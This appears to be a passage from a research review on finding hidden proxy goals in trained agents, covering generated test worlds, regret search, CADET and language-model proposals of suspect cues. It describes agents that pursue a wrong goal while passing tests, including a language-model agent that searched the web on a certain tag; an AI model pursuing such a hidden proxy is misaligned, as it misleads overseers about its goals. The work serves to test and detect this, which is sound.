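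The scenes tested recognition models, and the results give anyone who relies on a detector reason to be cautious. On real photographs, all the models in the main comparison scored 5 to 11 points lower when objects appeared in unusual combinations. In a separate check on an early version of the generated scenes, people recognised 98.3 percent of the main objects shown alone and 97.3 percent of those shown with objects they never normally appear with. A standard recognition model's score fell from 98 to 67 percent.

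A detector that fails to find gems in unfamiliar surroundings would reject many of the designer's best worlds. The worlds that passed would tend to have large, bright gems, which would make any agent look more interested in gems than it is. Some detectors are much less affected, so she should first compare her detector with human judgements on a sample of worlds, including some that it rejected.

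The agent she is testing may have the same weakness. If its ability to recognise an object depends on what is nearby, it may fail to recognise a gem that is not at a tower door, and then walk to the tower. The control world with only a gem does not fully rule this out, because the recognition model above did well on lone objects. A better control puts the gem next to something unfamiliar that the agent has no reason to seek, such as a haystack.

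### Using one generator for training and testing

Suppose the designer had trained her agent in generated worlds from the start. The generator nearly always adds ruins around a gem, so the agent learns to look for ruins. She then uses the same generator to make test worlds, and it adds ruins there too. The agent finds the gems and passes the test, even though it is looking for ruins.

If she suspects the ruins, she can look for them in the test worlds. She is less likely to notice a faint glow that the generator puts around every gem, and comparing the worlds will not help if they all have it. *MineTheGap* (2025) describes a similar problem with OpenBias, a tool that looks for biases in image models by asking questions about a list of possible biases. For the prompt "A lioness walking in tall grass", the list included the height of the grass and the colour of the animal. The tool missed the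 bias, partly because the images all looked alike.

Gairola and colleagues faced this risk because they trained some recognition models on scenes from the same generator that made their test. For one of these models, the gap between usual and unusual company shrank from 22.2 points to −0.8 on the generated test, but only from 5.5 to 3.9 points on real photographs. A tester who had only the generated scenes would have thought the problem was gone.

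The shared generator was probably not the main reason. A version of the model trained without those extra scenes, but with objects pasted into its training photos, did almost as well on the generated test, with a gap of −0.7 points. The photographs may also differ in ways other than which objects appear together. Even so, the comparison shows how much results from generated scenes can differ from results based on photographs.

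They also regenerated some of the scenes with a second generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On the original generator's scenes, a detector trained with their method scored 1.8 points higher for unusual company than for usual company. On the second generator's scenes, it scored 1.8 points lower. The gap for an ordinary detector also grew, from 7.6 to 10.6 points, so the second set seems to have been harder for both detectors. The training method still helped on the second generator's scenes, but it did not eliminate the detector's problem with unusual company.

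This was a fairly weak check, because the two generators belong to the same family and may share many biases. Comparing against a generator from another company would be a stronger check. But that generator would also have learned from photos and videos of the real world, so if kettles usually stand on stoves in that material, both generators may put them there. Agreement between them is good evidence against a quirk of one model, but much weaker evidence against a bias that comes from the real world.

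### Game engines and physical copies

A game engine avoids the generator's placement errors and its time limit. It can also break the laws of physics, so the designer can move the gem's shadow to the other side of the meadow or remove it. The drawbacks are that someone has to build each scene and that an agent trained on real camera images may not cope with the engine's graphics. The gem designer trained her agent in a simulator, so the engine should be her first choice for any pair that the generator cannot separate.

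For robots, the best check is often a physical copy of the scene, like those Choromanski and colleagues built to test their Veo simulator. The copy contains real objects with real surfaces, and an object appears beside the goal only if a person puts it there. This check is slow, and it can't separate a kettle from its shadow. But most of the things a generator repeatedly puts together don't have to occur together, and a person can separate them by hand. For example, a tester can put the kettle on the floor to find out whether a robot is looking for the kettle or the stove.

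## How can a proxy that nobody suspects be found?

The gem designer moved the tower because she had thought of it as a possible proxy. Suppose she never noticed that every gem in her training worlds was also on flat ground. Her agent may have learned to walk to the nearest flat patch. In her meadow world, the gem lies on flat ground and the tower stands on a ridge, so the agent walks to the gem and passes. The test has ruled out the tower but not flat ground, because she never put a gem on a slope. More prompts won't help unless one happens to mention slopes.

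A researcher can search for worlds in which the agent does badly for any reason, or look for better ways to list the proxies it might be pursuing.

### Searching for regret

*Regret* is the gap between the reward an agent earns in a world and the most that any policy could earn there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

If the gem is 20 steps away on a slope, the best policy earns 0.82. An agent that heads for flat ground earns nothing, so its regret is 0.82. A program that tries many worlds and keeps those with the highest regret could find the sloping ones without any information about slopes.

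Searching for low reward would work less well than searching for high regret. If a wall seals off the gem, every agent earns zero, and we learn nothing about their goals. Regret in that world is also zero, so a search for high regret skips it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives this as the reason PAIRED, an early method for designing training worlds automatically, maximised regret rather than failure.

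High regret doesn't prove that the agent has the wrong goal, since an agent with the right goal that stumbles on slopes would also have high regret. The designer still has to look at what the worst worlds have in common, guess the cue and test it with paired worlds. Measuring regret also won't reveal a proxy that doesn't reduce the agent's reward. The language-model agent that searched the web whenever it met a certain tag still answered about as many problems correctly, so its regret was close to zero.

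### Two theorems about training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents with regret search. An adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high, the agent trains on them, and the adversary picks again. They compare this with ordinary training, which maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the larger share after deployment. Let $\varepsilon$ be how far from the optimum training may stop, with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their first theorem concerns ordinary training. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy $\pi$ satisfies

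$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda^{\text{Train}})-\varepsilon$$

and therefore passes training, yet pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true reward there. Here $\Lambda^{\text{Train}}$ is the mix of training levels, and $C$ is the margin by which the distinguishing levels separate the two goals. If half of the deployment worlds were like the meadow, a tower-seeker would lose about 0.41 on average.

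The second theorem concerns *minimax expected regret*, which means choosing the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum satisfies

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon$$

for every mix $\Lambda$ of the available levels, including mixes that never occurred in training. The proof is short. If the agent can see which level it is in, one policy can be best in all of them, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and its average over any mix can't be higher.

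In the earlier example, where one world in 200 is a meadow, a tower-seeker passes ordinary training because its average loss is small. An adversary that can choose the meadow every time raises the average loss to 0.82.

The guarantee is weaker for an agent that sees only part of its world, because even the best policy may then have some unavoidable regret. It also weakens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst levels.

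A tester can use the adversary to search for worlds where the agent has high regret, without training the agent on them. If the highest regret across all available worlds is 0.01, then no proxy, suspected or not, lowers the agent's return by more than 0.01 in any of them. But no search can check every world, so failing to find high regret is much weaker evidence than knowing the maximum.

### How the search did in grid worlds

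Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first maze and on a dish in the second, which is a smaller version of the gem and the tower. The third was a version of *Keys and Chests* with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training levels, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and compared three training methods.

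- **Domain randomization** draws levels from the fixed mix.
- **Robust prioritized level replay (PLR)** also draws from the mix, but trains on the levels with the highest estimated regret and keeps them for reuse.
- **ACCEL** adds small random edits to those levels and keeps the edited versions if their regret is high.

The two regret-based methods need an estimate of the best possible reward. The researchers tried using the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level, and also the exact value, computed by a program that solved the maze.

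Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 percent of the training mix in the corner and keys mazes, or about 1 percent in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method prevented this at 1 percent, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact answer prevented it in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. The adversaries had no information about the proxy, but in nearly every set-up, distinguishing levels made up a larger share of the levels they chose than of the training mix.

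The exception was *Keys and Chests*, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when the adversary used the highest reward so far as its estimate of the best possible reward. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely earns a high reward by luck. The estimate therefore stays too low, and so does the estimated regret.

This problem would be worse for someone testing a finished agent. An agent that always seeks the tower never touches the gem in the meadow, so its highest and latest rewards there are both zero. The estimated regret is therefore also zero, even though this is exactly the world the search is meant to find.

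The search also depends on which levels it can reach. When training contained no distinguishing levels, as in the gem designer's case, ACCEL could prevent the wrong goal, but only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. The edits in the main experiments couldn't do this. The adversary worked without being told that the dish was a proxy, but somebody had to build a maze program that could put the cheese and the dish in different places.

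### What a generated world would have to supply

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the training reward stays reliable in unusual levels, but acknowledge that it may not. World models such as Genie 3 don't report whether the agent has touched the gem, so a search would need a second model to judge from the images whether the agent had earned a point. That model could learn the wrong goal too. If it trained on recordings in which every gem was at a tower door, it may give points for reaching towers, and the tower-seeker would then get full marks in the meadow.

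Güzel, Jackson and colleagues ran a search of this kind inside a learned world model in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025). They trained one model to draw the next frame of a Procgen game and another to predict rewards, using a million recorded steps from 200 levels of each game. An agent then practised only inside the generated games, more often from starting points where it seemed to have most to learn. In real, unseen levels of CoinRun it scored 6.20, compared with 5.36 for an agent trained in the same world model without favouring those starting points. In Maze the scores were 5.41 and 4.62.

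Prioritising generated worlds can therefore improve training, but nobody in that study was looking for a proxy. The method would probably miss one, because every generated game began from a recorded frame. If the recordings always showed the coin at the right-hand wall, every generated game would start with the coin there too.

The score that Güzel and colleagues used in place of regret has another weakness. *TRACED* (2025) explains that existing methods rely on substitutes for regret because nobody knows the best policy in a complex environment. Some of these substitutes are based on the agent's own prediction errors. Güzel and colleagues' score counts only the errors where things turn out better than the agent predicted. When a tower-seeker reaches a tower and finds no gem, things turn out worse than it predicted, so the error adds nothing to the score.

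A different player would give a better estimate of the best reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate agent for this, though it might learn the same proxy. In a generated valley, a person could take the keyboard and fetch the gem, but this is slow, and the search may need many worlds. At one minute per rollout, a tester who drew worlds at random would wait an average of 100 minutes for something that occurs in 1 world in 100, and about 69 days for something that occurs in 1 in 100,000.

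### Finding the generator's faults instead

A search for high regret also finds worlds that were generated with faults. Suppose the designer estimates the best possible reward from the distance to the gem in the opening image. Her agent's hidden proxy lowers its reward in 2 of 1,000 generated worlds, and in 20 others the gem vanishes before the agent reaches it. All 22 have high regret, but she can't learn anything about the agent from the 20 where the gem vanished. The better the search is at finding high regret, the more of these faulty worlds she'll collect.

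Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Where World Models Break* how readily a search can find such faults. They searched for valid starting conditions that made a world model's predictions badly wrong. Their main test, in which an agent pushes a block to a goal, had 12,016 possible starting conditions. With 64 tries, their method found a severe error in 54.7 percent of runs, compared with 10.9 percent for random search. In another task, changing only the agent's starting position raised the error in its predicted position from 13 to 89 pixels.

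Running the same world again with fresh randomness removes one-off faults, but a fault that returns every time looks just like a lasting flaw in the agent. Many of the errors Shi and colleagues found did come back. Conditions around the worst cases also had large errors, averaging 1.25 on their scale, compared with about 0.6 around ordinary cases.

Their search targeted the world model, so we can't tell from it how often a search for regret would run into such faults. The designer should at least watch each high-regret recording for missing or altered objects. She should then use a game engine, where the gem can't vanish, to rebuild the few worlds that pass this check.

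Generated worlds can also hide a policy's weaknesses. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang and colleagues warn that a world model that misrepresents failures can make a policy look ready for deployment even when small changes to the scene cause it to fail. A search for high-regret scenes could then miss scenes where the policy actually does badly.

### Removing things one at a time

A tester can also take objects out of ordinary scenes and see which removals change the agent's behaviour. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *CADET* for driving planners trained to imitate recorded human drivers. Such a planner might brake near a particular roadside object because drivers in the recordings often happened to brake there. The paper names no journal or conference, so it may not have been peer reviewed.

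The planner first turns its camera images into a list of detected objects. CADET deletes one object from the list, runs the planning step again and measures how far the planned route moves. It divides this by the largest such effect, which gives the object's influence $\tilde I$. It then uses distance, speed and position to calculate how plausible it is that the object could matter to the car, $\rho$. Leaving out an optional term for how much the influence varies between settings such as day and night, the score is

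$$\text{score}=\tilde I\,(1-\rho).$$

Objects with $\rho$ of 0.6 or more get a score of zero, and CADET flags anything above 0.5. The tester needs a rule for what ought to matter but doesn't have to name a suspected proxy.

To test the method, Guo and colleagues built 400 artificial scenes and a simple planner that always braked for mailboxes, and for billboards only when it was sunny. The average mailbox had an influence of 0.84 and a plausibility of 0.06, for a score of 0.79. The average vehicle in the car's path had nearly the same influence, 0.76, but a plausibility of 0.78, so CADET did not flag it. CADET found 89 percent of the planted shortcuts, and 95 percent of the objects it flagged were shortcuts. Flagging by influence alone found 92 percent of the shortcuts, but only 34 percent of the flagged objects were shortcuts.

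These scenes suit the method because the researchers planted the kind of shortcut that its rule can detect. The results on a real planner are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues audited SparseDrive, a published planner, on 81 frames of recorded driving with 4,016 detected objects. Removing an object that could plausibly matter moved the planned route about nine times as much as removing one that could not (0.046 against 0.005). But removing the most influential object of the second kind in each frame moved the route by 0.048 on average, which Guo and colleagues take as evidence that the planner occasionally relies heavily on irrelevant objects.

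That compares the largest of several dozen objects with an average, so some of the similarity is to be expected. Comparing the largest effect in each group would be fairer. There is also no independent record of which objects were irrelevant. When the researchers hid the flagged objects from the planner, its average distance from the human driver's route rose slightly, from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. They conclude that this measure can't detect reliance on the wrong cues, but some of the hidden objects may also have been useful.

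The gem designer could do the same in her simulator by taking an ordinary training world and deleting one object at a time, leaving the gem in place. A gem-seeker should still go to the gem after any deletion that leaves its path clear, while a tower-seeker will lose its way when the tower is deleted. This works well for objects, but she can't delete flat ground or the colour of the light. CADET has the same limit because it audits only the vehicles, people and other objects that the planner detects. Guo and colleagues add that it can miss a shortcut that depends a little on each of many objects.

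### Better lists of suspects

The easiest place for the designer to look for candidate proxies is her own training worlds. Her simulator stores the location of everything, so a short program can list whatever was near the gem in nearly every world, including the slope of the ground. The list will be long, and an agent may ignore most of what is on it. Brown and Young's predictions from training history could help rank the entries if she had preference data from similar agents.

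Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show in *UNMASK* that a classifier may not use a pattern found in its training data. They studied text classifiers trained to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. In the training data, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times higher when the word "never" appeared. To test whether a classifier used a suspected pattern, they removed the pattern while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the classifier's answer shifted. They confirmed 9 of 10 suspected patterns for the model BERT but only 6 for RoBERTa, although both had learned from the same data.

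Attribution maps can help find proxies by examining the model instead of the data. They highlight the parts of an image that most affect the model's output. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) describes how researchers made such maps for five images of each kind of object, consulted Wikipedia and ChatGPT, and then judged whether each highlighted feature belonged to the object or the background. Newer methods automate more of this work. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) looks for concepts inside an image classifier that become more active when training corrects a missed object and less active when it corrects a false alarm. *SPELUNKA* (2026) needs no defined task or labels, and found that a vision-language model linked smiling with being a "good person".

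These studies concern models that label or match images, not agents. Attribution maps of agents call for caution, because one in CoinRun highlighted the end wall, and the agent then walked straight through it. An attribution map can add a cue to the list, but a test is needed to show that the agent follows it.

### Asking a language model

Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model read training examples without their labels and propose patterns that might be proxies, each as a line of code that could check any text for the pattern. They kept only the patterns that correlated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data, and then made the edits described above. When they tested classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, they found no pattern that the classifiers used.

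This is close to what the gem designer needs. A model that accepts images could watch recordings of her training worlds and suggest what the gems have in common, and her simulator could check each suggestion. Decorrelated test worlds could replace the edits, though making them is much harder than deleting a word.

Language models are less dependable when they also choose the tests. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a puzzle from psychology. In the original version, the player learns that 2, 4, 6 fits a hidden rule and proposes other triples to work it out. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, get a yes each time, and never discover that any three rising numbers fit. The models often tested their guesses in this way. Prompts that made them consider opposites or track two rules at once helped,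 raising the average success rate from 42 to 56 percent among the six models that reasoned at length before answering.

A number puzzle is very different from a valley with a tower in it, and newer models may do better. Still, a model that takes the tower to be the proxy might keep requesting towers in new places and never request a gem on a slope. The designer should ask the model for rival explanations of the agent's behaviour, and for a world in which its leading explanation would fail.

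A language model and a world generator may also have the same blind spots, since both learn from what people write and film. None of these studies tests this. The two models may complement each other for objects that often appear together. A language model will readily suggest that a robot looks for the stove instead of the kettle, so that proxy is at least considered even if the generator can't separate the two objects.

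The greater danger is a cue that people rarely mention, such as camera height or a faint glow around every gem, because the language model may not name it and the generator may reproduce it in every world. The designer could measure how often these two failures coincide by training 20 reference agents, each with a different planted proxy. Suppose the language model fails to name 5 of the 20 cues and the generator fails to separate 5 from the intended goal. If the failures were unrelated, she would expect both methods to miss only one or two of the same cues. If both miss four or five, a second language model is unlikely to help much, and she would do better to randomize everything her simulator can vary and search the resulting worlds for regret.
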